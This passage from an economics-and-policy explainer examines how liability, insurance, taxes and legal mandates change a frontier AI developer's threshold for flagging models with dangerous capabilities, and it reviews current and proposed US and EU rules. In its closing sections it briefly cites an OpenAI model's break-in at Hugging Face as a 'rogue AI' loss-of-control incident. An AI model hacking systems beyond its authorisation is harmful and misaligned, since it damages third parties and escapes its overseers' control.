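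If a company goes bankrupt, it would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so the possibility of bankruptcy makes precautions cheaper for it. But if the chance of bankruptcy is 1%, the discount is only about 1%, so this hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

How much being judgment-proof matters for designation depends on how much the developer has at stake. In the test-score example, with H at $2 trillion, a developer with only $4 billion at stake causes an expected loss of about $29 billion per model. If strict liability puts $100 billion at stake, the loss falls to $2.0 billion, not far above the $0.9 billion under society's cutoff. But if only one suit in ten succeeds, the loss is still about $15 billion. For a company this rich, making suits more likely to succeed may do more good than finding money for damages beyond its assets.

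The $100 billion must still be available when victims need it, though. Much of an AI company's value is expected future profit, which a disaster could wipe out before a court reached a verdict.

### Punitive damages for smaller incidents

Some harms are too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and the worst might leave no courts to hear the case. But the same weakness in a model may also cause smaller incidents. In 2024, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed that courts add punitive damages in those cases to charge the developer for the larger risk it took.

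Suppose a missed capability has a 50% chance of causing a $1 billion incident and a 2% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. A developer with $100 billion expects to pay $0.5 billion for the incident and $2 billion for the disaster, so its cutoff is 17%. If a court could use punitive damages to take all $100 billion after the small incident, the developer would expect to pay $52 billion in total, and its cutoff would fall to about 1%. Punitive damages work well here because the small incident is 25 times as likely as the disaster.

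A $100 billion award for $1 billion of harm would be hard to defend in an American court. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the developer would expect to pay $7 billion and its cutoff would be 6.7%. Courts also usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop.

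A second objection is that courts would have to estimate damages for a disaster that never happened. They would do this badly, but so would a regulator estimating the same risk before release, and the court could at least learn from the incident. Developers might also learn to prevent small incidents without reducing the risk of a large one. To address this, Weil proposes tying damages to how much the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

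The proposal is weakest for kinds of disaster that have no smaller versions. A developer doesn't need to have had a smaller incident to be deterred, since the prospect of one is enough. But if a capability is likely to cause either an engineered pandemic or no harm at all, there is no smaller case in which to award the damages.

### Liability on the nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers would have strict, exclusive and limited liability to outsiders for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

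Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer, not from businesses that built products on its model. This reduces the number of lawsuits and means insurers have only one company to assess. The cap on damages is harder to justify because it seems to encourage carelessness. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a legal cap well above their assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would raise the actual limit. Without a cap, insurance might be unaffordable. Trout expects liability beyond roughly $200 billion to make developers do less without making them more careful.

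A $200 billion cap would be more than high enough in the running example, where the developer needs to face only $100 billion to choose society's cutoff. But if H were $2 trillion, the same cap would raise α only to 0.1, and the developer's cutoff odds would still be five times society's.

Paying for it is the bigger problem. Trout's later paper finds that even companies with several large commercial policies have no more than $20 billion of combined cover. Someone else would have to insure the remaining $180 billion. Trout suggests the government, which could charge developers risk-based premiums and spend the money on safety. Trout acknowledges that this would in effect be a tax.

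### When insurance makes a developer more careful

Insurance can move the cutoff in either direction. Suppose a developer with $4 billion at stake has to buy $20 billion of cover, and every claim succeeds. If the insurer examines each model and charges for the risk, the developer's cutoff falls from 11.1% to 2.4%. For a model with a 5% chance of having the capability, not designating it would add $1 billion to the premium, while designating it would cost about $0.5 billion on average, so the developer designates it.

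If the insurer instead charges the same premium whatever the developer does, and pays the $4 billion the developer would have owed, a missed capability costs the developer nothing, so the developer would never designate anything. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main reason to doubt that compulsory insurance would help.

Insurers in other industries have a mixed record of reducing harm. American car insurers jointly paid for an institute that rates how well cars survive crashes. In other markets, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm when something is already making companies too careless and the insurer can see and influence what they do.

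Trout finds several reasons for frontier AI companies to underinvest in safety. Safety research is expensive up front and helps competitors, companies are racing for market share, and the founders who do best may be those who most underestimate the risks. Being judgment-proof is a smaller part of the problem for losses small enough to insure, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay a $20 billion claim themselves. A $20 billion policy would therefore do little to raise what they have at stake, and any benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections, advice and research.

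The nuclear industry is the best evidence that this can happen. Nuclear insurers regularly send engineers to inspect plants. One of them, a mutual owned by the power companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer were removed as a result. But the institute's power came partly from the threat of regulation, not just from insurance. Nuclear plants also change slowly, while an AI insurer would have to reassess its clients every few months.

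Trout recommends one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers for catastrophes only. The mandate would bar developers from using insurers they own outright, since the risk would then stay inside the company. (Trout works for an AI insurer, though it didn't fund the research.) This would differ greatly from present policies, which almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout for any single error. If a policy had a limit of $5 million per claim, it would pay only $5 million in total for a data breach that led to 50 lawsuits.

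### Capital posted before deployment

A government could also collect the money before anything goes wrong. Tan proposes that developers place capital with an independent custodian before deploying a very powerful system, and forfeit the capital if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

In the earlier example, two competitors that would each lose $1 trillion if deployment failed should jointly require a prize of at least $233 billion before deploying, but one that expects its rival to deploy anyway would do so for about $11 billion. Tan calculates that closing this gap would require posted capital of twice the loss, or $2 trillion, and concedes that nobody could post that much. Posting $100 billion would raise the minimum prize for a competitor that expects its rival to deploy to only $22 billion.

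The proposal looks more practical as described in words than as written in the formula. In Tan's formula, the developer loses the capital only if the deployment fails, which has a 10% chance in the example, but in the description it loses the capital for skipping certification, even if nothing goes wrong. A certain loss deters ten times as much as a 10% chance of it. If the loss is certain, $200 billion would close the gap, and $100 billion would raise the required prize to $122 billion. Most companies couldn't afford even these sums, and the certifier would need its own cutoff for when a system is safe enough.

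Tan also considers sharing the prize, which would reduce the developer's loss from waiting rather than change its share of the harm. If the runner-up were guaranteed about 48% of the prize, neither competitor would gain by rushing. Companies that expect to win would be reluctant to sign such an agreement.

### Taxing the harm

A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues ask whether such a tax could make an AI developer behave as society would want.

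In the model, a developer sells licences for an algorithm to some or all of N households over two periods. Each licence is worth u to its user and does expected harm h to every household, including those without one. The developer suffers χh, where χ is 1 if it is as exposed as a household and 0 if it isn't exposed. It wants to release the algorithm whenever u is more than χh, but society should want a release only when u is more than (N + χ)h. With a million households, the developer tolerates at least a million times as much harm per household as society should.

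A tax on realized harm charges the developer for the damage its product does to the households. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, the developer then weighs the same costs and benefits as society, so it tests and releases as it should. The tax should equal the full harm here, rather than half of it as in the running example, because this developer charges each user the full value of the product and so bears the whole loss from holding it back (β is 1).

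But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose the regulator expects each licence to do $200 of harm, and the developer expects $50. The product is worth only $100 per user, so society should not want it released. The developer expects to pay $50 in tax and keep $50, so it releases the product. A harsher tax helps, but no tax on realized harm will deter a developer that is sure its product will do no harm.

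The same problem limits how well liability works for designation. Full liability lowers the cutoff to 0.25%, but a developer that puts the probability at 0.1% when the evidence supports 5% still won't designate. Liability gives the developer more reason to avoid being wrong, which may lead it to test more carefully, but it doesn't directly correct the estimate.

Limited liability makes the tax fail even when everyone agrees about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues model limited liability by capping the tax at the developer's sales revenue. Suppose each licence sells for $100 and has a 1% chance of doing $20,000 of damage. The expected harm is $200 per licence, so the developer should not release the product. But the developer can lose at most the $100 it took in, so it expects to pay $1 and keep $99.

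### Taxing expected harm, and testing before approval

The regulator could avoid both problems by charging in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. In the $200 example, a charge of $200 per licence would lead the developer to drop the product, however optimistic the developer was.

This approach fails when the developer chooses how widely to test. In the model, releasing the algorithm to a limited group in the first period may reveal how harmful it is, and a larger group makes learning something more likely. The test also exposes everyone else to harm. An optimistic developer thinks good results are more likely and expects more profit from them, so it wants to test on too many people. The regulator could raise the first-period tax to offset this, but the right amount depends on how optimistic the developer is. If the regulator asks, the developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic,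 because pessimists would pay less. A single rate for all developers would not be exactly right for any of them.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore turn to limits. If the risk is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it caps the number of people in the test, then approves the product or orders its withdrawal based on the results. The cap doesn't depend on what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and wants a test at least as large as the cap, so each tests on exactly the number of people allowed. A tax could do the same only by confiscating the revenue of any developer that chose a different number, so it would in effect be a limit.

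The result is strong partly because the model is simple. It measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, which rules out the possibility that the regulator is wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also let the developer choose how novel its algorithm would be, and found that testing plus approval did not guarantee an efficient outcome. The 2026 version leaves out that choice, and the same kind of policy reaches the optimum.

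Two other assumptions matter more for dangerous capabilities. In the model, harm is proportional to the number of users, so a small test does little harm and shows what a larger release would do. Misuse is different, since a thousand vetted testers may include no attackers, and one attacker may be enough for a disaster. The regulator and developer in the model also see the same test results and disagree only about the risk. In practice, the developer usually runs the tests, and a tax based on the results would give it a reason to test less thoroughly.

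Developers sometimes limit a release without a regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 while the company learned about the risks. In the paper's economic model, an unregulated developer may also limit release if it suffers some of the harm itself, but it tests on more people than it should.

### Taxes on profits, tokens and computing power

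Most taxes that politicians have proposed for AI would barely affect designation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys the options. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Neither tax charges a developer more for leaving a dangerous model undesignated.

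A 20% tax on profits would cut the developer's loss from over-designation from $0.5 billion to $0.4 billion, because the government would share the lost profit. If the developer still bore its full $4 billion loss from a missed capability, its cutoff would fall from 11.1% to 9.1%. If it could deduct that loss from its taxable profit, the cutoff wouldn't move. Faivre and Cen point out more generally that taxes on unusually high profits don't price particular harms. A tax on each token (a small piece of text that a model processes) has a similar weakness, because it falls equally on safe and dangerous models.

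To move the cutoff, a tax has to depend on whether the developer designates the model. The developer in the running example bears $4 billion of the harm and should bear $100 billion, so the government could charge $96 billion times the probability that an undesignated model has the capability. If that probability is 5%, the tax is $4.8 billion. But Faivre and Cen class the probability and cost of catastrophic risks as inherently speculative, and the developer would save more than $4 billion by getting the estimate lowered from 5% to 0.5%. Basing the tax on a simpler measure, such as a model's size, gives companies a reason to stay just under the threshold.

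A tax credit for designating would need far less money. In the running example, a credit of about $0.48 billion per designated model would lower the developer's cutoff to society's. In the test-score example, the government would pay about $0.28 billion per model on average, and society's expected loss would fall by $2.2 billion. Voters might object to paying AI companies for being careful, and a company could train harmless models to collect the credit. Faivre and Cen see a related danger in tax breaks for models that do well on safety benchmarks, since companies may learn to pass the test without reducing the risk.

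Even a tax that doesn't move the developer's cutoff can pay for better evidence. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 budget, and Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the industry would fund oversight more steadily. The government could spend that revenue on better elicitation, which in the earlier example was worth about $1.8 billion per model to society but less than $100 million to the developer.

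## When should the law set the cutoff itself?

Liability and taxes leave the cutoff to the developer and change what it pays for a bad choice. A mandate sets the cutoff directly. For example, a law could require developers to designate any model with more than a 0.5% chance of having a dangerous capability, and penalise any developer that doesn't, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This works even on a developer that could never pay for the damage from a disaster, but the regulator has to choose the cutoff.

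### Who knows, who can pay, who gets sued

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether companies or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Two of these factors clearly favour a mandate for frontier AI. The worst harms would exceed any developer's assets, and victims often couldn't trace an attack to a particular model.

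Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check everyone in advance. No agency could inspect every homeowner who cuts down a tree near a neighbour's garage, but one could check frontier models, because only a few companies build them. In the test-score example, replacing the developer's cutoff with society's saves about $2.2 billion per model, so an agency that spent $50 million checking each one would use about 2% of the gain.

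The developer knows more than the government about what its model can do and what a delay would cost, but the government may know more about the potential harm. Its agencies track attackers and know how well hospitals would cope with an epidemic.

### Using both at once

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out how the two should be combined. Each company spends x on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, q(x). If an accident does harm H, the best x for society minimises x + q(x)H. A company that faces only liability minimises

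x + q(x) × s × (the smaller of H and A)

where s and A are again the chance of a suit and the company's assets. It takes too little care if s is below 1 or A is below H. But it still takes more care when it knows that it is more dangerous, up to the limit of its assets.

The regulator knows only the average harm, so it sets one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

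In Shavell's example, accidents do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard on its own requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. Combining it with liability changes the answer:

| Company's assets | Chance of a suit | Best standard alongside liability | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Both |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Both |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Regulation alone |

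When liability works fairly well, the regulator can relax the standard, because the more dangerous companies will do more than it requires anyway. Using both liability and a standard is then better than using either alone. When lawsuits are unlikely or companies have few assets, no company does more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing.

Frontier AI is currently close to the last row. If the law set a 0.5% cutoff, based on an H of $200 billion, a developer that bears 2% of the harm and half of a $1 billion loss would choose a stricter cutoff only if it knew that H for its model was above $5 trillion. If better liability law raised its share of the harm to 25%, it would choose a stricter cutoff whenever H was above $400 billion. Liability reform and a mandate therefore work well together, but without the reform, the cutoff developers use would depend almost entirely on the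 mandate.

Shavell also considers a danger that only the regulator knows about. In the first row of the table, companies expect this danger to add $10,000 to the harm. If it actually adds $20,000, the best standard rises from $70 to $81. If it adds nothing, no standard is best, because the companies' fears already make them careful enough. A mandate is therefore most useful when developers underestimate the danger.

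### Prices versus quantities

Economists often prefer to put a price on harm and let companies decide how to respond. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains when a fixed limit does better. The regulator doesn't know exactly what precautions cost, so either policy will be somewhat wrong. If precautions turn out to be very expensive, companies will take fewer of them under a price but just as many under a fixed limit.

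Weitzman's result depends on two slopes. C is how fast the cost of one more unit of precaution rises as companies do more, and B is how fast its benefit falls. If the regulator's uncertainty about the cost has variance σ², the advantage of a price over a limit is

σ² × (C − B) / (2C²)

Suppose the precaution is testing. Each extra week costs $10 million more than the week before, and the regulator's estimate of the weekly cost is typically off by $20 million. If the benefit of another week falls by $2 million each week, a price is better by $16 million. The benefit might instead fall by $30 million each week, because the first few weeks catch nearly everything and stopping short of them would be disastrous. In that case, a fixed requirement is better by $40 million.

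This carries over well to the amount of testing but less well to designation, which is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose leaving a model undesignated would cause $10 billion of expected harm, and designating it would cost either $1 billion or $15 billion, with equal probability. Only the developer knows which, and it would bear the whole cost. A mandate costs society $8 billion on average. A $10 billion charge for not designating reduces that to $5.5 billion, because the developer designates the model if doing so costs $1 billion and otherwise pays the charge, leaving society with the $10 billion of expected harm. For a single model, there is no steep benefit curve to favour the mandate.

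A mandate can do better than a charge when several models are involved. Suppose two rivals have equally dangerous models, and attackers will do $40 billion of harm unless both developers designate, because they will use whichever model lacks safeguards. Suppose also that each developer's cost is again $1 billion or $15 billion, independently of the other's. A mandate then costs society $16 billion on average. With a $10 billion charge, both developers designate only a quarter of the time, and the average cost to society is $31 billion. A charge above $15 billion would work as well as the mandate, but the regulator would have to know how high the developers' costs could go.

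A charge also doesn't protect society from a regulator's error about H, since the regulator needs H to set the charge. Shavell points out that liability avoids this problem because courts act after the harm, when they can measure it.

### How wrong can a regulator be?

In the test-score example, a regulator can be very wrong and still do better than the developer. The middle column of this table gives society's expected loss per model when 5% of models have the capability, as before. The last column gives the loss when only 0.1% do, with all other assumptions unchanged.

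| Cutoff | 5% of models have the capability | 0.1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Society's best | $0.69 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Regulator's, with H ten times too high | $0.87 billion | $0.27 billion |
| Regulator's, with H ten times too low | $1.68 billion | $0.17 billion |
| Developer's own | $2.92 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Designate every model | $0.95 billion | $1.00 billion |

When 5% of models have the capability, no overestimate of H can make a mandate worse than the developer's own cutoff, because even designating every model costs only $0.95 billion. The mandated cutoff is higher than the developer's only if H is underestimated by a factor of more than 25. Even then, the mandate does no damage if it only sets a minimum standard, because the developer can still use its own stricter cutoff.

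Several assumptions here favour the mandate: the capability is fairly common, the developer bears very little of the harm, and the regulator sees the same unmanipulated test results as the developer and costs nothing to run.

Changing only the first assumption can reverse the result. When one model in a thousand has the capability, overestimating H about fivefold is enough to make the mandate worse than leaving the cutoff to the developer. Even a perfect regulator would save only about $65 million per model, so an agency that spent $100 million on each would cost more than it saved.

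This is a good reason to limit mandates to the frontier. California's AI law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The stated aim was to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

### What current laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but it sets no minimum cutoff that every developer must meet. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", for missing or misleading reports, or for not reporting a serious incident.

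Suppose one developer publishes a cutoff of 0.5% but actually uses 2%, while another publishes a cutoff of 20% and follows it. The first could be fined for breaking its own framework, but the second has complied, even though it is in practice ten times as tolerant of danger. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives developers some reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to make them less strict.

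The size of the fine matters too. If a developer in the running example were certain to be fined $1 million for every model it left undesignated, its cutoff would fall only from 11.11% to 11.09%.

Frameworks also differ in what they cover. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count, in which 9 of 12 published policies had capability thresholds. They also note that Anthropic's policy left its cybersecurity threshold undecided in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026. A law that enforces each developer's own framework may have nothing to enforce in areas the framework omits.

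New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). New York's RAISE Act also relies on the frameworks developers publish. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. Auditors could catch the developer that publishes 0.5% and uses 2%. That would be an improvement on California's law, which has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). But an auditor can't hold the second developer to a common cutoff if the law doesn't contain one.

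The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires more justification. Developers who follow it still propose the criteria, but they have to define what risk they will accept, allow a safety margin and justify their choices to the EU's AI Office.

### What Congress might require

The US government already makes some of these decisions itself. Under an executive order from June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set a classified threshold for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners. The NSA director in effect chooses both the capability threshold and the cutoff, and outsiders can see neither. The Federation of American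 Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot catch the agency's mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

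| Rule | Who chooses the cutoff | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York | The developer | The state, largely from the developer's own reports |
| Illinois | The developer | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with reasons | The EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly the developer, since there are no binding federal standards | Independent verifiers |
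| MONITOR Act | The government, when it approves each release | Independent verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |

The FRONTIER Act could still affect the cutoff through its verifiers. The July version, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so whoever decides what is acceptable would have a lot of influence. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts that version's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, much larger than California's. If leaving a model undesignated carried a fine of that size every day for a year, the developer's cutoff in the running example would fall from 11.1% to 3%.

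The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the combination Shavell recommends. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, so the Act could cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI never meant to release the model.

Even a government standard doesn't fix the cutoff unless it specifies how sure evaluators must be that a model is dangerous. If the Commerce Secretary can block any model that seems unacceptably dangerous, one Secretary might act on a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, while the next might require a 30% chance.

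### Slow rules and fast models

The usual argument against mandates is that the technology changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that regulation should start with transparency. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that researchers haven't yet agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench bad policies, though they also think waiting could leave society exposed. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a common minimum for biological weapons.

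Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's break-in. The law generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the break-in did neither. A state agency will review some of the law's definitions every year, such as that of a frontier model, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An early federal draft had a wider definition of a critical incident that didn't require actual harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

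Part of the answer is for the law to set the probability cutoff, which changes slowly, and let an agency set the score cutoff. A better test changes the right score cutoff but not the right probability cutoff. If such a test raised dangerous models' average score from 2 to 3, a law that kept the old score cutoff of −0.18 would cost society $0.55 billion per model, compared with $0.34 billion if the cutoff were updated. A law that required designation at a 0.5% probability that a model is dangerous would need no revision.

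An outdated mandate can also be better than none. Suppose H rises tenfold to $2 trillion while the law keeps its 0.5% cutoff. Society's expected loss is then $2.0 billion per model, compared with about $4.7 billion if a developer that bears 2% of the harm chooses the cutoff.

The delay before a law takes effect is a harder objection to answer. Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately. A minimum cutoff for models already near a capability threshold would probably be worth having sooner, even if it were only approximate.

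### Capture and gaming

Developers can also lobby for weak rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after industry pressure. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would adopt several state laws and then override the states. Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

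Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups draw the opposite conclusion from the industry's influence. They asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. A captured regulator might choose the same cutoff as the developer, but without a mandate the developer's cutoff already applies. Capture does more damage if the weak rule also blocks stricter state laws or protects developers from lawsuits. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act therefore describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

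A mandated cutoff can leave society worse off than no mandate if developers game the test. Suppose the law fixes one test and a score cutoff of −0.18, and developers learn to lower their models' scores without making them safer. If dangerous models then score 1 on average instead of 2, society's expected loss rises from $0.69 billion to about $1.7 billion per model. If their average score falls below about 0.5, the loss is greater than if developers set their own cutoff and didn't game the test.

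If the law sets the cutoff as a probability instead of a score but lets the developer estimate that probability, the developer can keep its own cutoff and appear to comply by understating the probability by a factor of 25. The regulator needs its own estimate, from tests that the developer hasn't seen and staff with enough access to run them properly. Government evaluators inside the company would help, provided that they know how to bring out a model's full capabilities and don't hope to work for the developer later.

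### Losses to users

A strict mandate would also restrict many harmless models. In the test-score example, users lose about $0.27 billion per model to needless safeguards under society's cutoff, compared with $0.04 billion under the developer's. Some of those users defend hospitals and power grids. The calculation already includes these losses in L, and society is still better off overall, but the users who bear them may not be the people the mandate protects.

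The law can reduce these losses by requiring different safeguards at different probabilities. In the earlier example with two safeguards, monitoring was worthwhile above about 0.1% and restricting access only above about 0.9%. A mandate with those two cutoffs would let most people keep using a model with a 0.5% chance of having the capability, while the developer monitored it for misuse. The mandate could also give vetted defenders early access to restricted models.
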